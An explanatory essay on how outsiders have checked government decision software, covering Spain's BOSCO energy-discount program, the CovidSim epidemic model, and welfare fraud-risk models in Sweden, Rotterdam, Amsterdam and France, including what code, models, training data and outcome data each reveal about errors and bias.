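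BOSCO applies fixed rules on matters such as income, pensions and family size rather than making predictions, so the regulations determine the correct answer for every applicant. An outsider can write a second program from the same regulations without seeing the government's code. Civio, a non-profit in Madrid that monitors public institutions, did this in 2018, when it worked with CNMC on an online calculator that told people whether they were entitled to the discount.

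Rejected applicants began contacting Civio, which could compare BOSCO's answers with its own reading of the rules. FSFE's *The social value of the freedom to study source code* describes a retired widow who had applied on the basis of her income. BOSCO rejected her, although her status as a widowed pensioner entitled her to the discount even if her income was over the limit. According to the Spanish Supreme Court's ruling on the case, *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), Civio also reported that the program required large families to give a form of consent that the regulations did not mention.

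Nobody could tell which of the two programs in New York was wrong, but in Spain people could settle a disagreement by reading the regulations. Still, a comparison that starts from complaints finds only some of the errors, because people the program wrongly approves have no reason to complain. It also can't show how common the errors are. FSFE reports that close to 1.5 million people received the discount after the government introduced BOSCO and stricter rules, down from 2.4 million before. An estimated 4.5 million met the criteria. Programming errors could explain some of that gap, but so could the new rules and eligible people who never applied.

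Outsiders cannot check a predictive model's score this way, because no regulation sets the correct risk score for a restaurant or a benefit claim. However, much of the code around the model also applies fixed rules. It selects which cases to score, joins records from different files and fills in missing values. Outsiders can test these steps against the agency's description, as Civio tested BOSCO. They can also recalculate a few scores by hand if the agency has published the model's coefficients. In Chicago, for instance, adding an on-site alcohol licence to an otherwise identical restaurant should raise the total by 0.411. If the program gave a different figure, either the program or the published table would be wrong.

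### The fight for BOSCO's code

Civio wanted the code to find out whether BOSCO contained other errors. It asked the ministry in 2018 for the technical specifications, the test results and the source code, and got no answer. In February 2019 Spain's transparency council ordered the ministry to release everything but the code, which it considered protected by intellectual property. Civio went to court and lost in December 2021 and again in April 2024. Both courts accepted the intellectual property argument and added that disclosure would endanger security.

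The Supreme Court overturned those decisions on 11 September 2025. It agreed that the state owned the copyright in BOSCO, a point Civio had already conceded. But it reasoned that copyright exists mainly to let creators recover their investment, which matters much less when a government writes a program to carry out a public duty. The risk of someone misusing the code was not enough alone to justify secrecy. The ministry could reduce that risk, for example by making Civio sign a confidentiality agreement.

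The government based its security argument partly on a report by the National Cryptologic Centre, which stated that disclosing source code makes any application's vulnerabilities more severe. The Tribunal Supremo accepted this but said that it applies to every program, so if it were reason enough to refuse, nobody could ever obtain source code under the transparency law. In the court's view, the lower courts should have weighed the particular risk against the public interest. The judges added that outside readers can also find security holes and get them fixed, and noted that Spain had published the code of Radar COVID, its contact-tracing app.

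The government also argued that it had already explained how BOSCO worked. By then Civio had the functional analysis, which described what the program was supposed to do, and a set of use cases. It has since posted both online. The judges decided that these documents were not enough, because only the code could show exactly whether the program's instructions matched the law. Part of their reasoning was that BOSCO does not explain its refusals, which makes errors harder to notice, and that an automated error affects every applicant in the same position.

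Under the ruling, transparency may sometimes require access to source code, and courts should weigh the interests in each case. The ministry must give the code to Civio but does not have to publish it. Civio (2025) describes the ruling more broadly in its announcement of the result, saying that it applies to any program used by public administrations that affects citizens.

Civio won the case, but the ministry had still not handed over the code at the end of 2025, according to Civio's annual report, which lists enforcing the ruling as a goal for 2026. More than seven years after its request, Civio still depended on complaints and documents to find BOSCO's errors, and could not check the program for errors that no applicant had noticed.

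### A British epidemic model with untidy code

On 16 March 2020, a team at Imperial College London led by Neil Ferguson published a report predicting how many people in Britain would die of COVID-19 and how many would need intensive care. The predictions came from CovidSim, a program that simulates an epidemic person by person. According to *Critiqued Coronavirus Simulation Gets Thumbs up from Code-Checking Efforts* (Chawla, 2020), CovidSim was one of several models that helped sway British politicians towards a lockdown. The team did not publish the code with the report. When it released a reworked version that spring, software engineers called the code "horrible" and "a buggy mess".

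They had some reason to worry. John Carmack, a well-known programmer who helped a little with the code, wrote in posts copied to the forum thread *COVID-19 CovidSim Model* that the program had originally been a single file of 15,000 lines that people had worked on for a decade. Code like that is hard to check because a change in one place can affect another thousands of lines away. It is more likely to contain errors, but that doesn't show that any particular result is wrong.

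Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, checked the results by rerunning all the simulations on a Cambridge computer with help from a colleague, Kacper Kornet. Eglen had co-founded Codecheck, a project that runs the programs behind scientific studies to see whether they produce the published findings. Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results* quotes the certificate, in which Eglen confirms that he reproduced the March report's results.

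This answered the suspicion that nobody could reproduce the figures from such untidy code. It did not rule out bugs, because a program with a bug will usually produce the same wrong figures on a different computer. To find that kind of error, someone would have to write a second program from the description of the model, as Hughes did for FST.

*Reproducing the long term predictions from Imperial College CovidSim Report 9* also used Imperial's code to reproduce the March predictions, then compared the model with the later course of the epidemic. It found that CovidSim would have forecast the data well if the team had assumed a higher initial R0, the average number of people whom each infected person infects when nobody is immune. That is some evidence that the code worked reasonably well, although it is easier to find an input that fits once the outcome is known. It also means that a large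 part of the forecasting error came from a number the scientists had entered, so correcting faults in the program would not have removed that part of the error.

### What code reading catches and misses

Reading the code is the best way to find a step that the agency never mentioned. Hughes's team suspected for some time that FST differed from its description, but only someone with the code could discover that it was dropping loci. Reading the code is also a good way to find a wrong threshold or a missing exception, if the reader can compare the code with something like a regulation or a scientific paper. Without a description of what the program should do, CheckFrequencyForRemoval, the function that dropped the loci, would look like an ordinary design choice.

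Reading the code is much less useful for finding errors in the data. When Allstate's volunteers misunderstood a variable in the first version of Chicago's model, the code could have been correct for the meaning they had in mind. An outsider would need to know how city staff recorded that variable to see the problem. A reader also usually can't tell how much an error matters. Adams could show that the function was capable of removing helpful evidence, but learning how often it changed a result took thousands of test runs.

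FST could not process many samples at once, so Matthews and colleagues had to write additional software to run their tests. They recommend that crime labs buying software favour products that allow such testing and come with records of past bugs, changes and test results.

Records of changes matter because code can be out of date by the time someone reads it. The state commission approved one version of FST, but the lab used another for most of the program's life. The approved version has never become public, and Matthews and colleagues could only imitate it by switching off the function. An agency could make such changes visible by publishing a set of invented cases with their scores, then rerunning the cases and publishing the new scores whenever it changed the program. Outsiders could then see which scores had changed and ask why, even if the agency considered the change to the program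 too small to report.

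## What outsiders found with different levels of access

The checks outsiders can run depend on the materials they can get. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, has examined models that European welfare authorities used to choose people for fraud investigations. Sweden's social insurance agency refused to release its model or code. Rotterdam handed over both, and Amsterdam went further by running the reporters' tests on its own records.

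In all three places, staff investigated people because a model had given them a high risk score. An investigator can ask for bank statements, summon people to meetings or visit their homes, and payments may be late in the meantime. An investigation can therefore harm people who were wrongly flagged, even if it finds no problems.

### Sweden: outcomes without the model

The Swedish agency Försäkringskassan pays parents who miss work to care for a sick child. Reporters from Lighthouse and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet first asked about its fraud models in October 2021. Over the next three years, according to Lighthouse Reports (2024), the agency rejected nearly all of their dozens of requests, and they went to court twice. It would not say how many people its models had flagged, because it thought fraudsters could use the information. When the reporters tested the agency by asking for figures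 it had already printed in its annual reports, it told them the figures were confidential.

The reporters got their data from ISF, the agency's supervisor, after the agency had refused to release it. ISF had used the data for a 2018 report, which concluded that the model for this benefit did not treat applicants equally. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* describes 6,129 cases that the agency investigated in 2017, with the result of each. The model had chosen 5,082 of them, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random.

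The random cases made most of the analysis possible. Because they were picked at random, they show roughly what share of applicants belongs to each group and how often each group makes mistakes. For example, men made up 44% of the random cases, so about 430,000 of that year's 977,730 applicants were probably men. Dividing the number of men the model flagged by 430,000 gives a man's chance of being flagged. The table compares groups this way.

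| Group | Compared with | Chance of being flagged | Chance of being flagged despite making no mistake | Chance that a flag was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | Over 1.5 times | Over 1.7 times | 0.93 times |
| Foreign background | Swedish background | Nearly 2.5 times | 2.4 times | 1.20 times |
| No university degree | Degree | 3.3 times | Over 3 times | 1.19 times |
| Income below the median | Income above it | 3.0 times | Over 3 times | 1.09 times |

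The model flagged about one applicant in 190, so a woman who had made no mistake still had less than a 1% chance of being flagged.

The evidence of unfairness is clearest for women. There was no sign in the random sample that women make more mistakes than men, yet the model flagged women more often, and its flags were correct slightly less often for them. The sample included only about 460 men and 590 women, so a difference of a few percentage points in how often men and women make mistakes could have gone unnoticed.

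For the other groups, the result depends on the measure. The model was right more often when it flagged people with a foreign background than when it flagged people with a Swedish background. The agency could cite this to justify checking people with a foreign background more closely. But they also accounted for a larger share of the flags than of the mistakes in the random sample, so by that measure the model flagged them disproportionately.

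The reporters also obtained a description of the agency's own fairness test and applied it to the data. A group fails the first step if its share of flagged cases is less than half or more than double its share of the random sample, or if the two shares differ by more than 30 percentage points. Men made up 44% of the random sample, so they would fail only if their share of flagged cases fell below 22%, with the model flagging about three and a half women for every man. A group that fails the first step can still pass the second if its share of flagged cases is within 10 points of its share of correctly flagged cases. Every group passed at least one step, so the agency could have kept using the model unchanged.

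The reporters used records from outside the model to question how the agency defined fraud. Agency caseworkers had checked a random sample of applications for days that the agency should not have paid. The agency counted any application with two or more such days as fraud, although nobody had investigated whether the parent meant to cheat. By that rule, nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes were fraudulent. If the agency had required four days instead, the figure would have been just over 6%. The agency refused to explain why it chose two.

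Försäkringskassan did not dispute the reporters' method or results. It replied that wrongly selecting some groups more often does not disadvantage them, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. It would not explain why it had a fairness test if being investigated did no harm.

Without the code, the model or even a list of inputs, the reporters could not find out why the model flagged so many women. It might have used gender directly, or something that differs between men and women, such as working hours. The reporters also could not check whether women with a foreign background fared worse than women overall or people with a foreign background overall, because ISF had supplied a separate file for each characteristic, with no way to match people across files.

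The agency stopped using the model in the summer of 2025, soon after Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, began an inspection. IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) closed the case that November without deciding whether the model had been lawful. In Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*, the agency said it had stopped so it could assess whether the model complied with the EU's new AI law. It had no plans to bring the model back, partly because employers now send the agency data on absences.

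### Rotterdam: running the model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by estimated risk of fraud. The consulting firm Accenture built the first version, and the city took over development in 2018. People in the top 10% could be investigated, and officials typically investigated 1,000 to 1,500 people a year.

Lighthouse Reports contacted dozens of cities, and Rotterdam agreed to release more than any other. Its first reply included the source code for training the model, a list of inputs, performance evaluations and a handbook for its data scientists. The city handed over the trained model about a year later, when it faced possible court action. It refused to release the training data for privacy reasons and instead sent charts showing the distribution of each input. But the code of the web file containing the charts also included the individual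 records behind them, so the city had accidentally released data on 12,707 people, without names or postcodes. When it realised this, it asked the reporters to delete the records, which they decided to do after publication.

Rotterdam's model consists of 500 decision trees. Each tree applies up to nine tests to a person's data, such as whether they are a woman, and each result determines the next test. Each tree then produces a number, and the model combines all 500 numbers into a score between 0 and 1. Chicago's model adds the same amount for every restaurant with an alcohol licence, but in Rotterdam being a woman can raise one person's score and lower another's, so the reporters had to run the model to see what it did.

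They tested most traits in two ways. First, they scored the real records and compared groups, such as men and women. A difference could come from gender or from something else, such as age, if the women in the file were younger. They then made two copies of the file, changed everyone to a man in one and to a woman in the other, and scored both. Since the copies were otherwise identical, any difference in scores had to come from gender.

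Some inputs had to change together. For example, a person with two children must also count as a parent. The reporters found more than 130 such rules by studying the source code and the records.

They set the high-risk threshold so that 10% of the real records were above it. The next table shows how that share varied.

| Records scored | Share above the threshold |
|---|---|
| All real records | 10% |
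| Real records of parents | Almost 17% |
| Real records of people with money problems | 17% |
| Everyone changed to a man | 9.0% |
| Everyone changed to a woman | 11.3% |
| Everyone changed to a parent of one child | 10.9% |
| Everyone given the profile of a migrant worker with poor Dutch | Over 16% |
| Everyone given the profile of a migrant mother | Over 26% |
| Everyone given the profile of a struggling single mother aged 28 | Over 28% |

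The figures for parents show why the second test was useful. Real parents were far more likely to be above the threshold, but having a child accounted for only a small part of the difference. Most of it came from other traits parents tend to share, such as having been in a long relationship.

Age affected scores more than any other input, and younger people scored higher. Changing only people's ages moved the average score between 0.45 and 0.559. About 20 other inputs described a person's languages and command of Dutch. When the reporters set these to poor Dutch for everyone, the model flagged 2.2 times as many people as when they set them to good Dutch. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers selecting people by language to be indirect discrimination by origin.

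The reporters also tested how personal characteristics changed invented people's positions in the ranking. In the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam starts in position 16,815, and anyone above 27,000 risks investigation. Changing him to a woman moves him up 4,542 places. Two children add 2,134, a recent separation from a long-term partner adds 3,267, and trouble paying bills adds 1,959. This puts the resulting person, whom the reporters called Sara, in position 28,717. These positions are approximate because the reporters did not have the city's real list, so they simulated 30,000 scores from the average and spread that the city gave them.

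Some of the worst problems were in the inputs. Caseworkers could write comments about a person, but the program recorded only whether they had written anything. "Shows desire to achieve results" and "shows no desire to achieve results" therefore had the same effect on the score. Another input was a number representing each person's language. About half the people had a 0, and the city did not know what the 0 meant.

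The training data included only 52 people under 27. A representative sample of the same size would have had about 880, since about 7% of the city's welfare recipients were under 27. Age was nevertheless the model's most important input. About half of the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with about 21% of recipients the city investigated at random. The city had investigated many of the others because of anonymous tips or campaigns that targeted particular groups, such as men in one postcode. Its records also did not distinguish honest mistakes from deliberate fraud.

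According to internal documents, the model was 50% more accurate than random selection. If that refers to the hit rate, about 32 of every 100 people investigated would have broken a rule, compared with 21 under random selection. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the city's performance graph for the reporters, called the model "essentially random guessing". That seems too harsh if the hit rate rose by half, but about two-thirds of the people investigated would still have done nothing wrong.

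The accidental release did not include the results of past investigations, and the city refused to provide them. The reporters could therefore show that the model gave women and young people higher scores, but not whether these groups broke the rules more often. In Sweden, the reporters had the results but not the model.

Outsiders could suspect discrimination without all this material. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that anyone who examined the model's categories could have identified its biases before the city used it. There is good evidence for this. Rotterdam's Court of Audit named fluency in Dutch as a possible source of discrimination in 2021, two years before the reporters published their tests. But a list of inputs could not have shown how much language affected the score, or that the program ignored what caseworkers wrote.

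A list of inputs can also show that an assurance is false. In a government answer published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, Rotterdam reported that its internal auditors were satisfied with the steps taken to prevent bias, partly because the inputs excluded legally protected characteristics such as nationality. However, the inputs included gender and marital status, which Dutch equal treatment law also protects.

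Rotterdam accepted the reporters' overall findings and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions. The city had changed the model's inputs four times before it stopped using the model in 2021, so the reporters were explaining the faults of a model no longer in use. According to another Pulitzer Center article, the city paused the model after outside auditors found that people could not tell whether the model had flagged them and that some of the data could produce biased results.

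### Amsterdam: a city that ran the reporters' tests

Amsterdam wanted to avoid Rotterdam's mistakes. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, a model to identify welfare applications that needed a closer look. Caseworkers already did this, but more than half of the resulting investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped the model would flag fewer people and be right more often.

The designers chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how much each input adds to a score. It used 15 inputs, including a person's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, age and nationality, as well as postcodes, which can reveal a person's likely ethnic background. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, and it flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

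When Lighthouse Reports asked for documents, code and data in early 2023, the city complied immediately. It provided several versions of the model but could not legally share records of individual applicants. *The Limits of Ethical AI*, by Lighthouse Reports, describes how reporters instead wrote tests that city officials ran on the real records, sending back totals for each group. With these totals, reporters could compare the model's errors by gender, age, nationality and parenthood at each stage of the project.

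The next table shows the original model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. TP is the number of people it flagged correctly, FP is the number it flagged wrongly, and TN is the number it correctly did not flag.

| Measure | Formula | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | (TP + FP) / everyone | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone | FP / everyone | 13.7% | 17.7% |
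| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating | FP / (FP + TN) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | FP / (TP + FP) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures, but by the fourth it treated Dutch applicants worse, because it was more often wrong when it flagged them. The measures can disagree in this way because the percentages imply that about 47% of Dutch applicants and 60% of non-Dutch applicants needed investigating. When groups differ like this, an imperfect model cannot make the last two measures equal and also catch the same share of the cases that need investigating in each group. The difference between the groups might not be real, though, because it depends on the judgement of city staff, who might have been quicker to suspect non-Dutch applicants.

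The city chose the second measure because it wanted each group to bear the same share of needless investigations. The original model failed by that standard, wrongly flagging non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

To reduce the gap between nationalities, the analysts reweighted the training data. They gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less among people who had needed investigation, and did the reverse among people who hadn't. This weakened the link in the data between having a non-Western nationality and needing investigation, so the model was less likely to use other inputs as proxies for nationality. The two groups' rates became almost equal. But the model treated full-time parents even worse than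 before, relative to other people. The gap in the share of flags that were wrong also grew substantially.

The city then tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications in mid-2023, and the bias reversed. The table shows which groups the model and the caseworkers each wrongly flagged more often.

| Stage | By nationality | By gender |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers, without the model | Dutch | Women |
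| Original model, in testing | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, in testing | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly any better at choosing them. Lighthouse thinks the threshold of 0.56 was too low. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. A higher threshold could have fixed the excess flagging, but not necessarily the bias.

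Nobody has fully explained why the bias reversed. Chance may have contributed, because the pilot was small. If half of the 1,600 applicants were men and the model wrongly flagged 15% of them, a rate 22% higher among women would fall just short of the usual standard for ruling out chance.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that project manager Paul de Koning wanted another 12 months to improve the model but could not say for certain that it did not discriminate. Groot Wassink said it would have been very hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consultancy Deloitte. The city returned applications to caseworkers, whom its tests had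 found biased against women and Dutch nationals.

Because the city ran the tests, the reporters had to trust the totals it sent them. The city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. The totals also covered only one characteristic at a time. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that reweighting by nationality might still leave the model unfair to women with a migration background. As in Sweden, the reporters could not test this.

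Still, they learned much more from the totals than from the city's public description. The national Algorithm Register's entry, *Researchworthiness*, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use. It still says that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process and is better than staff at choosing applications to investigate. The pilot did not support either claim, but the entry does not include the pilot's results.

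### What each item can answer

The table below compares the four kinds of material. Outcome data here means the results of investigations, broken down by group.

| Question | Source code | Trained model | Training data | Outcome data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the program discard or garble information? | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |
| How much does one trait change a score? | No | Yes | Only by fitting a new model | No |
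| Which groups does the model flag most often? | No | Only with realistic records to score | Only with the model | Yes |
| Did the model have too few examples of some group? | No | No | Yes | No |
| Which groups does it wrongly flag most often? | No | No | Only with the model and past results | Yes |
| Do some groups break the rules more often? | No | No | Only with results for random cases | Only if it includes random cases |

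The reporters obtained all of this material through requests or accidental disclosure. None of the three authorities open-sourced its model, so these cases are better evidence for giving skilled outsiders access than for publishing everything. The reporters worked for years and had academic experts review their methods, whereas the same files might have gone unread in a public repository.

The cases are also limited as evidence that outsiders find faults officials miss, because an official body had already found bias in each one: ISF in Sweden, and the cities themselves in Rotterdam and Amsterdam. Outsiders mainly measured the bias more fully and told the public about it. But they also found things officials had not reported, such as how Amsterdam's model treated parents, which the city had not checked.

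Since agencies can refuse requests, outsiders may learn least about the worst models. Amsterdam was open partly because it was confident that its model was fair, while Sweden's agency released almost nothing about a model that its own supervisor had criticised. Feathers's *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* describes American agencies that either never answered requests about fraud software or withheld test results as confidential.

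Requests also take time. The Swedish data were seven years old when the reporters published their findings, and Rotterdam's model had been out of use for more than a year. If Rotterdam had published its code in 2017, anyone could have looked for faults such as the discarded comments while the model was still ranking people. Publication could also help people accused of welfare fraud. Gilman (2026), in *Code and Consequences*, argues that hearings are essentially useless to them if nobody can see how the system works. With a public copy of the model, a claimant or their lawyer could work out what had raised the claimant's score.

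An agency could provide much of this benefit without publishing people's records. Lighthouse published its code, its results and invented records that resemble Rotterdam's training data. Versluis (2025) used this material to replicate and extend the analysis in a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology. Rotterdam could have released similar material in 2017, together with the trained model and a count of correct and wrong flags for each group.

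## France's benefit-control model: from refusal to publication

Outsiders could explain how Rotterdam's model worked only after the city had stopped using it. By contrast, France's family benefits agency, the Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF), published the code and coefficients of its newest model in January 2026, the month it began using it. CNAF had refused to do this for the previous version, and when it published the new one, it was already defending its risk scores before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court.

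### What the model predicts

CNAF's local offices pay family, housing and income benefits to 13.8 million households a month. The amounts depend largely on what claimants declare about their income, work and family, and the rules are complicated, so some households get too much and others too little. The model is designed to detect only overpayments. CAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining Données entrantes » 2026* (2026), the technical note that accompanied the code, defines the target as an overpayment that totals at least €600 and lasts at least six months. In a random sample, 18% of files had such an overpayment.

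This target does not separate mistakes from fraud. Only 7% of the checks the model prompted in 2024 ended in a finding of fraud, and CNAF says nearly all its checks look for errors in declarations. CNAF left underpayments out of the target partly because it estimates that 10% of them remain uncorrected after two years, compared with 60% of overpayments.

Every month the agency scores every household and gives investigators a list with the highest scores first. Investigators can depart from this order, for example to shorten the route between home visits. Of the 31.5 million checks in 2024, 92% were automatic corrections based on data from other public bodies. The model prompted 166,000, or about 0.5%.

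Its share of home visits is far larger, at 46% according to CAF's note. But the note also reports that a third of the model's 166,000 checks were home visits. That would be about 55,000 of the year's 91,000 visits, or 61%, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. On these visits, investigators can examine any document in the home and question the neighbours, according to *Mémoire en réplique*, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh's December 2025 brief for the organisations suing CNAF.

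### Old versions released, the current one withheld

For years CNAF refused to disclose the code of the model it was using, as the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2026) recalls in a statement on the court case. The agency argued that fraudsters could exploit the code. In March 2023, after the group had taken the dispute to France's commission on access to administrative documents, CNAF released parts of older versions, which gave critics the inputs and coefficients of the 2010 and 2014 models.

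With those coefficients, La Quadrature du Net could score typical households without seeing anyone's file, just as anyone can score an invented restaurant with Chicago's model. It lists a low income, unemployment, the minimum income benefit and disability benefits among the factors that raise a score. The group published its report on 27 November 2023. Couturier, a member of parliament, then asked the minister in *Procédures discriminatoires sur les algorithmes de la CAF* what the government would do to correct the discrimination and compensate claimants.

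The old coefficients were weaker evidence about the households CNAF was scoring at the time, because since late 2019 it had been using another model, designed in 2018, whose inputs and weights could have been different. The critics had a manual for the 2018 model but not its coefficients. La Quadrature du Net formally requested that model on 28 January 2026, after CNAF had replaced it. Unless CNAF releases it, outsiders cannot recalculate any score from the six years it was in use.

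### What CNAF released in January 2026

On 15 January 2026 CNAF put four programs on its website, along with the technical note. The table shows what this release contained.

| Material | Published? |
|---|---|
| Code that calculates the scores | Yes |
| Coefficients | Yes, in the code and, as multipliers on the odds, in the note |
| Code that selected the inputs and fitted the model | No, but the note describes the method |
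| Training records | No, only the share of files with each characteristic and how many of those had a large overpayment |
| Accuracy of the scores | No, only the measures that CNAF plans to track |
| Analysis of which groups get high scores | Only its conclusion |
| Error rates by group | No |
| The 2018 model | No |

Anyone can therefore work out how a change in a household's circumstances would affect its score. But the release gives no way to tell how often the model is right, or whether it wrongly flags some groups more than others.

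### Two formulas and one score

The new model consists of two logistic regressions, because France has changed how claimants declare their income. Since March 2025, or October 2024 in five pilot areas, the state has filled in the quarterly declarations for two benefits with data from employers and social security bodies. One is the minimum income benefit, the *revenu de solidarité active* (RSA), and the other is the *prime d'activité*, which tops up low wages. Pre-filling should prevent many errors, but checks can go back two years. CNAF therefore uses one formula with 17 inputs for months before the change and another with 11 inputs for months after it. The score is their average, weighted by time:

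score = (P₁ × M₁ + P₂ × M₂) / (P₁ + P₂)

M₁ and M₂ are the results of the two formulas, and P₁ and P₂ are the numbers of months each one covers, up to 24 in total. On 1 September 2026, for example, a household outside the pilot areas had six months under the old system and 18 under the new one. If the formulas gave 0.30 and 0.20, its score was (6 × 0.30 + 18 × 0.20) / 24, or 0.225. From March 2027, the score uses only the second formula.

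The next table shows some of the multipliers from CAF's note. As in Chicago's model, each one multiplies the odds, here the odds of a large overpayment. A dash means the formula does not use the input.

| Characteristic | Before pre-filling | After pre-filling |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatedly corrected pre-filled income downwards, without verification | – | 2.9 |
| Total benefits over €1,400 a month | 1.9 | 2.9 |
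| Total benefits of €200 to €1,400 a month | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| *Prime d'activité* over €250 a month | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Child over 19 in the household | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| RSA over €560 a month | 1.8 | – |
| Two or more changes in RSA entitlement in two years | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Partner without work | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Both partners working | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Income at least twice the minimum wage | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| File managed by a guardianship body | 0.3 | 0.3 |

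Under the second formula, an invented couple who each earn more than twice the minimum wage and receive less than €200 a month in benefits get a combined multiplier of 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. A single parent who earns the minimum wage and receives €600 a month, including €260 of *prime d'activité*, gets 1.8 × 2.6 = 4.68. The parent's odds of a large overpayment are therefore nearly 15 times the couple's. If the couple had a 3% chance of one, the parent would have about a 31% chance.

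If the parent also corrects the pre-filled income downwards in at least two declarations, by an average of more than €150 a month, and the unit responsible does not examine the corrections, the odds are multiplied by a further 2.9. This raises the parent's probability from 31% to 57%, which is less than double. CNAF writes that the risk score is multiplied by 2.9, but that factor applies only to the odds.

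The note also suggests a problem with how the agency estimated that multiplier. The agency used checks covering October 2021 to March 2023, before pre-filling began, so nobody in the sample could have corrected a pre-filled figure. It matched the files with the income data it now uses for pre-filling, and seems to have treated people who had declared less than those data showed as if they had made such a correction. But someone who sees the official figure and changes it may have a good reason, such as an employer's mistake, and could be right more often than someone who declared less without seeing it. CNAF can test this once it has random checks from the new system.

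The note's summary lists child support as a factor that increases risk, but the detailed table shows that households that declare no child support get the same multiplier, 1.9, as those that declare some. Together, these households make up 55% of files. The input probably separates people who fill in quarterly income declarations from people who don't, and has little to do with child support.

### How CNAF chose the data and inputs

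CNAF trained the model on 12,000 files picked at random for checking, 6,000 in each of two years. This avoids the problem in Rotterdam, where many of the training cases came from tips and targeted campaigns. CNAF also keeps the formula fixed for several years instead of updating it with the results of new checks, and does not use past checks as inputs. It says this rules out feedback loops, which is true of loops that run through the training data.

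The score can still affect the check itself. According to Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, a study that CNAF commissioned from the sociologist Vincent Dubois found that investigators tend to treat a file's selection as a presumption of fraud. An official told Dubois that some thought, "if I'm here, there's something, so I have to find it". Random training data keep this bias out of the next model but do not protect the household under investigation.

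When choosing inputs, CNAF kept a sensitive characteristic only if benefit rules could explain its link to overpayments. It dropped gender and address because no rule gave a reason to use them, but kept children's ages because entitlements end at certain ages. It excluded nationality even though some rules differ for foreigners, and left out records of phone calls and visits to its website. Disability benefits passed this first review, but the agency later dropped them because they added too little to the prediction. They are therefore not an input to the new model, although La Quadrature du Net listed them as a factor in January 2026.

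CNAF set up an ethics committee in March 2025 and discussed the model with it at several stages. One member asked for an analysis of the input that records whether the claimant and partner work, and CNAF concluded that this input did not directly discriminate by family type. After consulting the committee, the agency decided to monitor which groups the model selects for checks, how many checks it prompts, and how far the score determines whom investigators choose. CNAF will share the results with the committee and may then make changes.

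CNAF also plans to compare the model's hit rate and the amounts investigators find with the results of choosing files at random or by the highest total benefits over six months. This is a useful test because a simple rule did nearly as well as a complicated model in Boston. But the note contains no results, not even from testing the formula on past files.

### What critics found in the code

Two weeks after the release, the organisations' lawyer, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, responded in *Mémoire en observations*, a court filing signed on 30 January 2026. Ó Cobhthaigh identifies the multipliers above 1 that reflect family situation or economic vulnerability, both of which French discrimination law protects. They include those for having a partner without work, having a child over 19, receiving RSA or the *prime d'activité*, and receiving more than €200 a month in total benefits. Ó Cobhthaigh argues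 that each multiplier discriminates directly, because it makes a household more likely to be checked than an otherwise identical one.

CNAF accepts that several inputs reflect a household's economic situation, but considers this unavoidable because many benefits depend on income. According to the filing, it also argues that it needs the criteria to calculate what it owes each household. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh answers that using a fact to select people for investigation disadvantages them, whereas using it to calculate a benefit does not. That distinction is sound, but CNAF can still argue that an input is justified if it predicts overpayments. The agency's figures give this argument some support. Investigators found a large overpayment in 42% of the files with more than €250 a month of *prime d'activité*, compared with 11% of those with none.

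Some of the filing's readings are weaker than others. It treats the child support input as discrimination based on family situation, although the same multiplier applies to the half of all files that declare no child support. It also objects that the score rises for families who receive the *complément familial*, a supplement for those with at least three children, but does not mention that family allowances lower it. In the first formula, a family with three children that receives the standard amount of both has a combined multiplier of 1.4 × 0.8 = 1.12 rather than 1.4. In one place, the filing describes a self-employment input as salaried work. Readers can catch these mistakes because the coefficients are public.

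The code also limits the input for the activity of a household's children, such as study or work, to children over 16, a detail missing from the note. Apart from that detail, the filing could have taken nearly all of its argument about the inputs from the note, because CNAF had printed the multipliers there.

### What other documents showed

The strongest evidence about groups came from *Les personas*, an internal profile of the households that the models target, which CNAF did not include in the release. Its statistics department had completed the study in October 2025. CNAF gave it to the ethics committee, where some of the organisations suing the agency have seats. According to their lawyer, CNAF did not mark it as confidential. The organisations submitted it to the court in December.

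The study compared all claimants in 2024 with the 5% who had the highest scores, under both the 2018 model and the new one. According to Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, these groups were over-represented among the highest scores under both models:

- single parents, especially single mothers
- households with children
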